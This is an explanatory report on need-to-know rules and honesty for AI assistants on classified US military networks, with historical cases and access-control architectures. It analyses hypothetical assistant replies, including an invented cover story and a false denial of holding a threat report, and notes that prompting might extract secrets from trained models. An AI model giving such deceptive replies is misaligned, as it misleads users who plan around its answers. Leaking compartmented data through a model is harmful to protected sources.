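# Need-to-know rules and honesty toward users in classified military and intelligence AI

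## Classified information, need-to-know and what honesty means for an AI system

Classified information is information that a government restricts because its release could damage national security. Governments rank it by the damage they expect, vet the people who may handle it, and limit each person to the parts their work requires. In the past two years, the United States has put general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, onto networks that carry this information. An assistant on one of these networks may have facts that one user is allowed to see and another is not. Security rules require it to withhold those facts from the second user, but that user also needs honest answers because people will plan operations around them. These two requirements can conflict.

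### Levels, clearances and compartments

The United States has three classification levels. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, defined them by the harm that an official could reasonably expect from disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Other countries have similar systems (Britain's levels are OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET). A clearance is an official decision, made after a background investigation, that a person can be trusted with information up to a given level.

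That finding establishes that someone is trustworthy enough for Top Secret material in general, but not which Top Secret material their job calls for. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person gets a particular secret only if their duties require it. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, quotes an example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the data company Unstructured. Raymond says an analyst who works on Iraq has no business reading reports from covert agents on Chinese military technology. The rule applies even to loyal analysts because it limits the loss if one person turns out to be disloyal or has their password stolen.

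For much classified material, whoever holds a document decides whether a colleague needs it. For the most sensitive material, agencies instead keep a list of the people allowed to see it. A compartment is a named set of secrets open only to people who have been individually admitted, whatever their clearance. An official "reads in" each new person, usually with a briefing and a signed agreement. In a security label such as TOP SECRET//HCS, the first part gives the document's classification level and the second gives its compartment, here one for intelligence from human sources. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not give access to every Top Secret file, and even people with twenty years of service may not be allowed to ask about the work of someone in the same office.

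A special access program adds protections beyond those of its classification level. The existence of some of these programs is itself secret, so even a refusal to discuss one can reveal classified information. The US Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft for seven years before the Pentagon acknowledged it in 1988. During those years, the reply "I can't discuss the F-117" would have given away much of the secret.

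### Where a language model's information comes from

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one fragment at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers called parameters. Developers train the model by having it predict the next fragment across an enormous body of text and adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. Training leaves traces of many facts in the parameters. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen data, such as a command's own reports, and it changes the same parameters.

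Other information reaches the model only when someone uses it. In retrieval, ordinary software searches a library for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the text that the model works from. An operator can also put instructions ahead of every conversation, such as an order to avoid certain subjects. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) calls what a model learned in training its parametric knowledge, and the information in the text it works from in-context knowledge.

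Secrecy is much easier to enforce when software retrieves documents than when a model has been trained on them. A report in a library still has its security label when the software finds it, so the software can check the label against the user's access before passing anything on. German describes commercial systems of this kind, in which an Iraq analyst's assistant draws on a library that contains documents on Iraq but none on China, and the system often erases the exchange when the session ends. A model's parameters have no such labels, and if developers trained one model on everything an intelligence agency holds, Raymond says, "compartmentalization goes out the window."

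German adds that the right prompting could draw out any confidential file in a model's training data. That is probably too strong, since models do not retain everything. Li and colleagues note that what a model has internalised often differs from its training text. This is little comfort to a security officer, who cannot list which secrets the model holds. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, described the dilemma to German: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." But a model given too little information cannot do its job.

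### Where the systems run now

The most widely used system, GenAI.mil, is unclassified. The Defense Department (which also calls itself the Department of War) opened the portal in December 2025 to give service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models. Google's Gemini came first, and Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported the arrival of Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the department's rating for cloud computing environments that handle sensitive but unclassified information.

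Use of GenAI.mil has grown quickly, and the Department of War counted over 1.6 million users in the first six months. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, gave a total of 1.7 million users out of 3 million personnel, with about half a million using such tools nearly every day. Mazol said roughly 80,000 were using generative AI when the current administration began. In the same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed that larger figure to a top official. A week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the portal, so the two officials must have been counting different things or at different dates. Mazol's total seems safer because it fits the department's earlier count.

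Classified deployment is harder to measure. Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial frontier model on the department's classified networks, through a 2024 deal with the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight firms to bring their technology to Impact Levels 6 and 7. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Level 6 is for information up to Secret. DefenseScoop ties Level 7 to Top Secret and other highly sensitive information, while Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* mentions only "highly restricted data".

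These were only agreements, and the systems were not yet running. DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight firms already had authorisation for classified networks, and Federal News Network found it unclear when the models would arrive or what the department would use them for. Harper reports that in September Mazol was still describing future plans, saying the department would spread frontier models to its Secret and Top Secret networks and into special access programs.

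Some of the replacements were already in use by then, however. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael on how users of Maven, a Palantir system for analysing intelligence, compared newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok with Claude. They were able to compare them because the department was replacing Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude, that Maven's had moved months earlier, and that the rest would move by the end of the month. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the company's exclusion on 25 September. By 5 October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report that Prensa Libre published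 as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). That was about a month after President Trump's original six-month deadline.

None of this addresses need-to-know. An enclave, a network or computing environment approved for information up to a stated level, separates data by level. Two people on the same Secret enclave can still belong to different compartments, and an Impact Level does not stop an assistant from passing facts from one to the other. The problem is more serious if the models do enter special access programs, where most people in the building may not be allowed to know even a program's name.

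### The convoy planner

In a hypothetical case, an army planner with a Secret clearance is arranging a supply convoy and asks the assistant whether route B is safe on Thursday. Everything the planner is allowed to see looks good. The road is paved, the bridges can carry the vehicles, and nobody has attacked traffic there for months.

But an intelligence report in a compartment closed to the planner contains a warning that an armed group intends to ambush traffic on route B on Thursday. The warning came from an agent inside the group, where only a handful of people know of the plan. If word spreads that the army knows too, the group may work out who talked, and the agent may die.

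Suppose the assistant can access this report because it also serves intelligence staff who are read in. (Whether anyone should build it that way is a separate matter.) The planner's question is a normal part of the job, and drivers' lives depend on the answer, but the rules forbid the assistant to share the one fact that settles it.

### Four parts of honesty

Whether the assistant can obey those rules and stay honest depends on what "honest" covers. Li and colleagues found many definitions in the research on language models. Some researchers require only that a model not say things it does not believe. Others include non-deception and accuracy about uncertainty, and one definition requires that a model be able to put into words everything its internal states represent. Li and colleagues themselves define honesty as self-knowledge (recognising what one does and does not know) and self-expression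 (faithfully conveying what one knows, whether from training or from documents at hand).

An assistant that has the ambush report and leaves it out of its answer does not seem to have failed at self-expression, although a strict reading of the term would say it has. The survey defines self-expression as an ability, and the failures it describes are those of models that have an answer but cannot reliably produce it. An assistant that gives an intelligence officer the full answer and the planner a shorter one has that ability. The question is whether it treats the planner honestly, and to judge that, it helps to divide honesty into four requirements, which a single answer can meet or fail separately.

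One part of honesty is saying only what one believes. Whether a language model has beliefs in the human sense is contested, so here the assistant's "belief" about route B means, roughly, the answer it would give, from the same documents, to someone with full access. If it would tell an intelligence officer that the route is dangerous but tells the planner that the route is safe, the second statement is a lie in every sense that matters to the planner. This definition is imperfect because a model can also get the officer's answer wrong.

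Another part of honesty is not creating false beliefs, and the test is what the listener ends up believing. A speaker can mislead without saying anything false, by choosing which truths to mention or by letting a wrong assumption stand.

Honesty in a fuller sense also includes volunteering important information. A mechanic who checks the oil, notices that the brakes are worn through and returns the car without mentioning them has not lied, but most customers would still feel cheated. Need-to-know rules deliberately restrict this kind of openness, and people who work with secrets accept that their colleagues will sometimes withhold important information from them.

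The last is stating uncertainty accurately, and here there is a standard measure. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% come true. In the notation of Li and colleagues, with *y* the truth, *ŷ* the model's prediction and *x* the question:

P( *ŷ* = *y* | conf(*x*, *ŷ*) = *p* ) = *p*, for every *p* between 0 and 1.

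Withholding information can do serious damage here without showing up in the average. In a hypothetical year, planners ask an assistant about 1,000 routes, and each time it answers that the route is safe with 95% confidence. For 960 of the routes there is no hidden report, and 912 of them, or 95%, prove safe. For the other 40, a compartment holds a warning, and only 8 prove safe. Overall, 920 of the 1,000 routes, or 92%, are safe. The expected calibration error, a common score that averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, is therefore 0.03, which looks respectable. But on the 40 routes where the assistant withheld a warning, the gap is 75 percentage points.

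An assistant with no access to the warnings would give the same answers and earn the same score. Nobody could fairly call it dishonest, because its evidence supports the 95% figure. Its users would still drive into the same ambushes, so an assistant's honesty does not guarantee that a planner knows enough.

### Four ways of withholding

Withholding means not giving a user information that the system has, by any method. It need not deceive the user, and how misleading it is depends on the system's wording.

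In a silent omission, the assistant leaves something out of its answer and gives no sign of doing so. When the planner asks whether route B is safe on Thursday, the assistant replies that the road is paved, that its bridges will take the load and that the logs show no attack for months. These statements are all true, but the reply withholds what matters. It also creates a false belief, because the planner asked about safety and will read a list of good points as a yes. The same omission would have been harmless if the planner had asked only how long the road is. Adding just "so the risk is low" would make the reply a lie, because the assistant's own documents contradict it.

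In an open refusal, the system says that it won't answer, as in "I can't tell you whether route B is safe on Thursday." This states nothing false and doesn't mislead the planner. It falls short only of the duty to volunteer information, and only slightly, because the planner now knows to ask someone else. But an open refusal can reveal secrets. If the assistant talks freely about routes A and C but refuses to discuss B, the planner and anyone the planner tells can guess roughly what the hidden report contains.

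A non-confirming answer neither confirms nor denies that the information exists. The assistant might say that it does not comment on whether any route has restricted reporting. This protects the agent only if the assistant always gives the same reply about routes that have none. If it gives that reply only about route B, the reply reveals as much as an open refusal would. Uniform use is honest in a limited sense, but it is hard to reconcile with volunteering what matters and stating uncertainty accurately, because the planner gets no indication of whether Thursday is worse than any other day. A planner who sees the same reply many times will probably stop noticing it.

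A cover story is a false statement given to protect a secret. The assistant could reply that engineers have closed route B on Thursday to repair a bridge. This breaks the rules against saying what one does not believe and creating false beliefs, and it expresses certainty without any basis. But it would keep the drivers off the road, which the silent omission would not. Cover stories are tempting because the most dishonest of these replies is not the most dangerous one for this convoy. The harm falls instead on a second unit that changes its plans around the false closure, or on the assistant's credibility once an engineer points out that nobody is repairing the bridge.

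A false denial is a cover story about the system itself, in which the system says it lacks information it holds, such as "I have no reports of threats to route B." Unlike the invented bridge repair, a false denial does nothing to keep the convoy off the road. It is also easy for a language model to produce, because the same sentence is correct when the library has no such reports. The planner cannot tell from the wording whether it is true.

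## How people withhold secrets from colleagues, and what it has cost

Before designers decide what an assistant should withhold, they need to list who will rely on its answers and what each person could get wrong without the missing fact. For the convoy, the list includes the planner who typed the question, the commander who approves the route, the drivers who follow it, and perhaps a neighbouring unit that copies it because the plan looked sound. Most of these people will never read the assistant's answer, so a caveat in it may not reach them.

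Armed forces had this problem long before they used language models. A failed hostage rescue in 1980 shows in unusual detail what can happen when people guarding a secret do not work out who needs to know which part of it.

### The rescue mission in Iran

On 4 November 1979 Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. To rescue them, the Pentagon planned to fly eight helicopters nearly 600 nautical miles from the aircraft carrier Nimitz, at night and close to the ground, to a refuelling site called Desert One. C-130 transport planes would meet them there with fuel and the ground troops. The plan needed six working helicopters at Desert One. On 24 April 1980 only five were fit to go on, and the force abandoned the mission. As it prepared to leave, a helicopter hit a C-130, and eight men died.

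Six senior officers under a retired admiral, James Holloway, then reviewed the operation. They wrote frankly about secrecy in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980). The task force's weather team had known that dust could hang in the air over parts of Iran. The information came from a 1970 intelligence survey, which the task force had by December 1979, and the weather annex to the operation plan eventually included a table of how often the dust occurred, by place and month. The helicopter pilots said nobody had told them about the dust, and the C-130 pilots had not heard of it either. About three hours into the flight, the helicopters flew into a cloud of it, and within another hour they flew into a larger, denser one.

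Pilots normally talk to their forecasters directly, but to protect the operation, the task force put its forecasters in the intelligence section and kept them away from the aircrews. The pilots got only the weather information that an intelligence officer carried to the training sites, and the forecasters heard nothing back. A pilot who had never heard of suspended dust had no reason to ask about it, and the forecasters, who could have mentioned it, never met the pilots. Nothing in the reviewers' account suggests that anyone thought the dust was too secret for pilots.

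Secrecy did more direct damage once the helicopters were in the air. The pilots flew in radio silence and took it to mean that all was well. When the dust broke up the formation, the leader turned around and landed, unable to tell whether the others had gone on. The pilot of helicopter 5, whose instruments were failing, headed back to the carrier. He was 25 minutes from the edge of the dust and about 55 minutes from Desert One, where the weather was clear. The lead C-130 crew knew about the dust cloud and the clear weather ahead, but strict limits on radio use kept them from telling him. He later told the reviewers that he would probably have continued if he had known, and his would have been the sixth working helicopter. A silent omission would mislead the convoy planner in much the same way.

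It is less clear how far secrecy caused the failure. The reviewers thought that putting pilots and forecasters in the same room was unlikely to have changed the outcome that night, although better-informed pilots might have turned back early and kept the chance of a second attempt. They were more confident that the radio limits had mattered. They insisted that no single act or omission caused the failure. Some of the missing knowledge also had little to do with secrecy. For example, the crew of helicopter 6 abandoned it in the desert after a warning of a possible crack in a rotor blade. Nobody had found such a crack in that model in more than 38,000 flight hours, and since 1974 the Air Force had let its own versions fly at moderate speed for up to five hours after the warning. The warning had come up in training, but the planners had not researched it for the crews.

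The crews received no warning about dust, but someone gave them an unevaluated report about Iranian radar that they should not have had in that form. It contradicted the analysts' final conclusions and may have affected how high some of the pilots flew.

The reviewers for the Joint Chiefs of Staff were torn over secrecy as a whole, and called it easily their most controversial issue. The hostages' captors might have killed them at the first hint of a rescue, and the secret held until the aircraft had left Iran. But secrecy was also why no independent group tested the plan and the force never held a full rehearsal. At Desert One, some pilots did not recognise the people giving them orders. An official who had sat in on a briefing of the Joint Chiefs wrote, in a document published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, of wondering "how they could know what they pretended to know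 about feasibilities".

The reviewers recommended "selective disclosure rather than minimum disclosure". They still wanted a very strict need-to-know rule, but one based on what each person has to decide rather than on how little each person can be told. They thought most of their proposed changes would not have endangered the secret, but admitted that nobody could say how far the rules could have been loosened before it leaked.

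### Need-to-know after September 11

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the relevant facts were scattered across the files of several organisations. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Information*, a 2011 review for Congress, recounts that the 9/11 Commission and the congressional intelligence committees found there had been many clues, but nobody could bring them together. Some information went unshared because of inertia. In other cases, officials stopped analysts from sharing it to preserve the "wall" between intelligence work and criminal investigation.

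According to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, an FBI agent on a criminal case wanted to join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar in late August 2001, two weeks before al-Mihdhar helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. An FBI analyst told the agent that the "wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations forbade it. The Commission found that everyone involved was confused about the rules, which would have let the agent take part. It also argued that agencies punished people for sharing too much and seldom rewarded them for sharing enough, so a cautious official would nearly always withhold information.

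The Congressional Research Service also quotes the WMD Commission, which investigated the intelligence failures over Iraq's weapons. The commission thought a rigid need-to-know rule could not work on a network, because the provider of a report cannot know when a distant user needs it. This objection is somewhat weaker when the user asks an AI assistant, because the assistant receives the question, and a question about route B on Thursday comes close to proving a need to know. An assistant still would not have helped the pilots in 1980, because they did not know to ask.

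### Ways to withhold without misleading

Intelligence agencies have long divided some reports in two, with the full account above a line and a version for wider release below it. An official could once tear off the lower part and hand it over. The rules for these tear lines are in *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. A tear line gives the substance of a report without identifying its sources or methods. It can be vaguer than the original, but its facts and judgments must be consistent with it. For route B it might read, "Credible reporting indicates a threat to traffic on route B on Thursday."

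If a report has no tear line, anyone who needs one can have their agency request it. The agency that wrote the report generally has seven days to respond, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans. It must justify a refusal, and the requester can appeal to the head of that agency. But the directive may not help the convoy, because it lets agencies leave compartmented information out of tear lines. Someone inside the compartment would have to decide that protecting the planner's drivers justified an exception. A planner who doesn't know the warning exists also won't request a tear line.

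Intelligence Community Directive 501, issued in January 2009, was meant to help people in that position. *Improving Protection While Expanding Access* explains that the directive separates discovery (learning that a report exists) from retrieval (getting its contents). Nextgov's *DNI releases new information-sharing policy* (2009) describes agencies as "stewards" of their information who are responsible for providing it to others, and analysts as responsible for finding out what other agencies hold and asking for it. The directive called for all intelligence to be discoverable by automated search, but guidance issued in May 2009 allowed exemptions, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which tracks government secrecy.

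An analyst who finds a report but cannot open it writes to its steward. ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009) requires the steward to accept the analyst's account of their job as proof of need-to-know, unless there is specific information to the contrary. To refuse because of risk, the steward must show with specific facts that the risk significantly outweighs the need. If the analyst's side disputes the refusal, senior officials from both agencies review it. These officials normally have clearance for everything and can settle on a partial or sanitised version. The time limits add up to 40 working days before a dispute reaches the Director of National Intelligence, but there is a faster track when lives are at risk.

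These rules would do little for the convoy planner, who is not on an intelligence agency's staff. Letting people discover that a report exists can also leak what it says. If a search for "route B Thursday" returns a single locked report from a human-source compartment, the searcher has learned most of the secret.

A deconfliction officer can work much faster. This officer sees both the ordinary plans and the secret ones, and keeps friendly operations from getting in each other's way. When a planner submits a convoy's route, the officer can reply "not that route" without giving a reason. Navies handle submarines similarly. A small staff knows where each boat is and assigns them separate waters. Britain and France did not tell each other where their missile submarines patrolled, and in February 2009 two of them collided in the Atlantic.

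Telling a planner "Not that route" protects the drivers without saying anything false. But it only works if planners submit every route, including those that look safe, as route B does. It also helps if the same officer settles routine conflicts, such as two convoys due on one bridge, because then a refusal does not necessarily mean there is a secret.

Directive 203, the standard for intelligence analysis, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources. According to ODNI's *ICD 203*, that can include the information's age and completeness and whether an enemy may have planted it. The summary in ODNI's *Objectivity* adds that analysts must explain the uncertainty in their major judgments and keep intelligence separate from their own assumptions. A source note would have warned the helicopter crews that nobody had evaluated the radar report.

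Telling the convoy planner that "patrol logs up to Tuesday show no attacks on route B" is much better than saying "the risk is low", because the planner can see how narrow the evidence is. But an analyst who had read the ambush report and wrote only that would still be silently leaving the report out, so source notes help most when the writer adds that the reader may not have access to some reporting.

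All these directives appear in the archived list on ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* page, with a note that the policies are under review, so agencies should check the current wording before building software around them.

### Where the rules allow cover stories

American rules on cover stories depend on the audience. Under military deception doctrine, commanders may deceive an adversary but may not deliberately mislead the American public, Congress or the news media. The rules on deceiving colleagues are less clear. Pentagon security rules from the 1990s let contractors on an unacknowledged special access program tell a cover story to people with no need to know, which could include people with clearances. The program's security officer had to approve the story first. The Pentagon's main directive on cover is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how extensive the practice is today.

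The Holloway group wanted more use of cover stories, but for an interesting reason. It thought that units from different services could have trained together more often if a well-designed story had explained the activity to outsiders. The lie would have faced outward so that people inside the operation could share more. That is very different from telling the convoy planner that engineers have closed a bridge. The planner is relying on the answer to keep people alive, and a model that invents a repair has no officer's approval for the story. (Whether a lie could ever be justified there is a separate question.)

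### The case for compartments

The strongest evidence for strict compartments comes from people who had clearances and abused them. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began spying for Moscow in 1985, betrayed agents inside the Soviet Union, at least ten of whom were executed. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI, searched the bureau's case files to see whether investigators suspected him. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 State Department cables and gave them to WikiLeaks. The Congressional Research Service links that leak to the cables' wide availability. It also points out that foreign agents who fool a background check are very rare, while people who take bribes or grow disenchanted are much more common. A clearance granted years earlier is little protection against them.

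Compartments did little to stop Ames, whose job gave him access to agents' names, but they would have stopped Manning, who had no need for most of those cables. Hanssen's case is the closest to an AI assistant. A tool that answers questions across every compartment would be at least as useful to a spy as to a planner, and it could put the agent who reported the ambush in the same danger as the agents Ames got killed.

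The benefits of sharing are harder to measure, because the public eventually learns about leaks but usually not about warnings that were never passed on, yet the case for it is still strong. Reviews of the 2009 Fort Hood shooting and the attempted airliner bombing that Christmas found serious obstacles to sharing even after years of reform. By 2011, officials were describing technology that records who has opened a report, which makes wider access less dangerous than it was when Hanssen was spying.

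On balance, the evidence supports keeping sources and bulk files tightly compartmented while passing on the conclusions that people must act on. The planner needs to know that route B is ruled out on Thursday, but not who said so. This will not always work, because sometimes only one person could have supplied the warning, and any change of route would expose them. Someone with access to both the intelligence and the convoy plans should therefore make the decision. The table shows what each person in the convoy case would need to know.

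| Who relies on the answer | Decision | Harm of not knowing | Device that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy planner | Which route to use on Thursday | Sends the convoy into the ambush | Deconfliction officer who can rule out route B without a reason |
| Commander | Whether to approve the plan, and with what escort | Accepts a risk that nobody has described | Tear line giving the threat and the credibility of its source |
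| Convoy leader and drivers | Where to turn if the chosen road is blocked | Divert onto route B | Written order, based on the tear line, that puts route B off limits |
| Planner in a neighbouring unit | Whether to reuse route B | Sends a second convoy into the same ambush | Deconfliction check on every planned movement |
| Analyst writing the area's threat assessment | How to rate route B | Gives a low rating that other units then rely on | Search under Directive 501, and a statement of sources and gaps under Directive 203 |

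## Choosing where in the system the secret is kept

In the example, the convoy planner's assistant had the ambush report only because one system served both the planner and the intelligence staff. Engineers can instead run a separate model in each enclave, or run one model and have software check security labels before passing it any document. They can also train a separate component for each compartment and switch it on only for people who are read in. Or they can give one model access to everything and rely on it to withhold secrets. The choice determines whether the model that answers the planner ever has the secret, and therefore what kind of failure would endanger the agent inside the armed group.

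### The Bell-LaPadula rule

Around 1973 D. E. Bell and L. LaPadula, of the Mitre Corporation, published the first formal model of a secure operating system. Cristiá and Rossi (2020), in *Automated Proof of Bell-LaPadula Security Properties*, restate its access rule. Number the classification levels so that a higher number means a more damaging secret. A user with level *n2* and compartments *c2* may read an item with level *n1* and compartments *c1* only if

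*n1* ≤ *n2* and *c1* ⊆ *c2*

where ⊆ means that every compartment in *c1* is also in *c2*.

Suppose that Confidential counts as 1, Secret as 2 and Top Secret as 3, and that the ambush report is Secret and belongs to a compartment called H. The planner has a Secret clearance and no compartments. That clearance is high enough (2 ≤ 2), but {H} is not a subset of the empty set, so the planner may not read the report. A Top Secret clearance would make no difference. An intelligence officer with a Secret clearance who is read into H may read the report.

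Bell and LaPadula added a further rule, the *-property (pronounced "star property"), which matters even more for AI. It bars a program from reading secret files while it can write to less secret ones, because it could copy from one to the other. Cristiá and Rossi explain that the rule is so blunt because an operating system controls which files a program opens, but not what the program does with the contents. Much the same is true when the program is a language model. An assistant that reads the ambush report and then writes an answer to the planner does what the *-property forbids, however carefully it words the answer. Bell and LaPadula's model made exceptions for "trusted" programs, which somebody had checked would not misuse their access, but nobody has checked a large language model to that standard.

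Security researchers now mostly prefer a different test, non-interference, which J. Goguen and J. Meseguer proposed in 1982. Under this test, nothing a user sees may depend on secrets the user cannot read. The planner would get the same answer about route B whether or not the ambush report existed. This protects the agent very well but prevents the assistant from ever warning the planner.

### Why a model takes on every label in its training data

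*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) builds the Bell-LaPadula rule into software that sits between a user and an AI model. When the software combines labelled items, the result takes the highest classification level among them and all of their compartments. A summary that draws on a Secret report in compartment H and a Top Secret report in compartment K is therefore Top Secret and belongs to both compartments.

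The same reasoning applies to a model trained on the two reports. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023) points out that current models mix information from all their training data and cannot use only part of it. Most of the model's answers would not depend on the report in K, but nobody could show which ones. If an agency trained a model on everything it holds, only people read into every compartment could use it, and there may be no such people.

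An agency could instead train a separate model for each set of compartments a user can access. Each person either has or lacks access to each compartment, so ten compartments allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different sets, and an eleventh doubles the number. Many of these sets will have no users in practice, but the agency would still need another model whenever someone was given a new combination.

### Separate models and filtered libraries

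Keeping a separate model in each enclave is the oldest of the four designs. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft had deployed a model with no internet connection for US intelligence agencies to use on Top Secret information. An executive called it the first major language model to run that way. This design keeps Top Secret material off the Secret network, but it cannot keep compartments apart within either network.

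Filtered retrieval can keep compartments apart without a second model, but the software should check which labels the planner may read before it searches. If it searches the whole library and then removes forbidden passages, the planner could infer from unusually sparse results that something is missing.

This design also lets one model serve everyone, and an agency can remove someone from a compartment just by changing a list. But the software must also control what people do with the answers. If an officer who is read into H asks for a summary of Thursday's threats and saves it in a folder that the planner's assistant can search, the filter will let the assistant retrieve it unless the software has marked the summary as belonging to H. The *-property is meant to prevent this kind of copying.

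### Filters are only as good as labels

A filter checks only a document's label, so if a clerk leaves H off the ambush report, the planner's assistant will quote the report. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If someone puts an ordinary report of roadside bombs into H by habit, the planner misses a warning that nobody needed to hide, and the assistant's answer doesn't show that anything is missing.

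The Pentagon considers its own classification labels poor. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a memo that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg issued on 5 October 2026. Within six months, the department is to begin a small trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, the first rulings on whether a kind of information is secret and at what level. Until now, only specially designated officials have made those rulings.

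In his memo, Feinberg blames outdated procedures for incorrect classifications. He says these errors trap data in "stovepipes", slow down innovation and delay the release of information to the public. In August, officials seeking ideas from industry had said hundreds of people were classifying information with archaic programs. They also described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of roughly 140 million pages on paper.

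Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could help with both kinds of mislabelling. He thought a mistake would not matter much for the vast majority of information. For the rest, he worried that an AI system could make mistakes faster than people do, and that nobody might catch them before the information reached an ally with weak cybersecurity. He also questioned how short the pilot seemed. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models it would use.

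For a filtered assistant, the pattern of errors matters as well as the rate. Hundreds of officials make different mistakes, but a single system that misapplies one rule could put the same wrong label on every report of a certain type, and the filter would then expose or hide all of them. An agency should probably have people check samples from each compartment separately, because an average over millions of routine pages would obscure a failure in a small compartment like H.

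### The plan to train on classified data

Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) note in *DOMBA* that retrieval alone may not teach a model an organisation's terminology or writing style. Training the model on the organisation's own documents can teach it both.

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's account of the report, the department had previously let models read classified data but not learn from it. Training could make surveillance reports and battlefield assessments part of a model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, company staff would need clearances to see it, and the department would first test how well models did with unclassified material.

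According to German, the news drew immediate criticism, and compartments may have been one reason. It is not clear what happened next. Vincent's September article on the department's classified models covers the change of suppliers but not training. On the unclassified side, Fortune (2026) reported that the military version of ChatGPT would keep data within its own environment and not use it to train its models.

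The plan's danger depends mostly on which data the department chooses. If it trained a model only on Secret reports outside any compartment and ran it only on a Secret enclave, the model would be labeled Secret, and the access rule would let everyone there use it. This arrangement would still weaken the looser kind of need-to-know, because an Iraq analyst could ask about China. But one report from H in the training data would put the whole model into H, and engineers have no dependable way to remove a report afterwards except by retraining the model without it.

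### Components for each compartment

In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) try to keep the benefits of training without mixing secrets from different compartments. Each compartment gets its own adapter, a small set of extra parameters that engineers train while leaving the original model unchanged. When somebody logs in, the surrounding software looks up their access and switches on only the adapters they may use. The team proved that every answer then comes only from the original model and permitted adapters, as long as the login system works and users cannot tamper with their credentials.

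They tested the idea on two open models with seven and eight billion parameters, using topics in five public datasets as stand-ins for compartments. One test compared a model's answers with the right adapter and with a wrong one. On SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, the gap in exactly correct answers reached about 50 percentage points, so most of what the models had learned was in the adapter. On one medical dataset the gap was close to zero, because the team had divided similar texts into artificial groups. An auditor using statistical attacks could nearly always tell which adapter was active.

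Serving people who belong to several compartments is difficult. With two topics from SimpleQA and the larger model, switching on both adapters at once left a gap of 20 points, and merging them into one adapter left 18. Training a new adapter on both topics together gave 59. The first two gaps were smaller because the adapters interfered with each other and gave authorised users worse answers, not because secrets leaked. With more than two topics, running adapters side by side degraded the model catastrophically.

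Training an adapter for each combination works much better, but then there are again 1,024 access sets to train for. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer than the maximum. They also concede that their method does not support deep hierarchies with arbitrary overlaps, which is a fair description of intelligence compartments. *AC-LoRA* (Lazier and colleagues, 2025) avoids training the combinations by merging the responses of several adapters. This matched or beat other ways of mixing them, though on only two datasets.

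In DOMBA (double model balancing), Segal and colleagues instead divide an organisation's access levels, which in intelligence would be compartments, into two groups and train one model on each. When the system writes an answer, both models score every possible next word, and the system uses the lower score for each word. A word that only one model scores highly therefore becomes unlikely.

The score is a relative probability. For each model, it is the probability of a word divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities of all words:

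*r*(*word*) = *p*(*word*) / *GM*(*p*)

The system takes the minimum of *r₁* and *r₂* for each word and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the answer so far reads "On Thursday, route B will be". The model that learned from the ambush report gives "attacked" a score of 300, and the other gives it 2, so the combined score is 2. An average would be 151. Segal and colleagues prove that taking the minimum gives the best possible limit on how far the combination can favour a word beyond what either model would do alone.

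Authorised users need to get past this suppression. For each access level, engineers copy the model that has not seen that level's documents and train the copy on them. Users with that access get the copy in place of the original, so both models have been trained on the material and taking the minimum no longer suppresses it.

The tests used 22,742 reviews of 50 films, with each film as an access level, and 10,829 recipes for ten kinds of dish. One measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On new recipes that the user had permission to see, DOMBA scored 16.9, close to the 15.6 of a model trained on everything. A separate model for each dish scored 27.9 because it had so little training data. In another test, an attacker tried to tell secret phrases from decoys. Guessing would score 0.5. The attacker scored 0.81 on recipes and 0.83 on films against the model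 trained on everything, but 0.54 and 0.62 against DOMBA.

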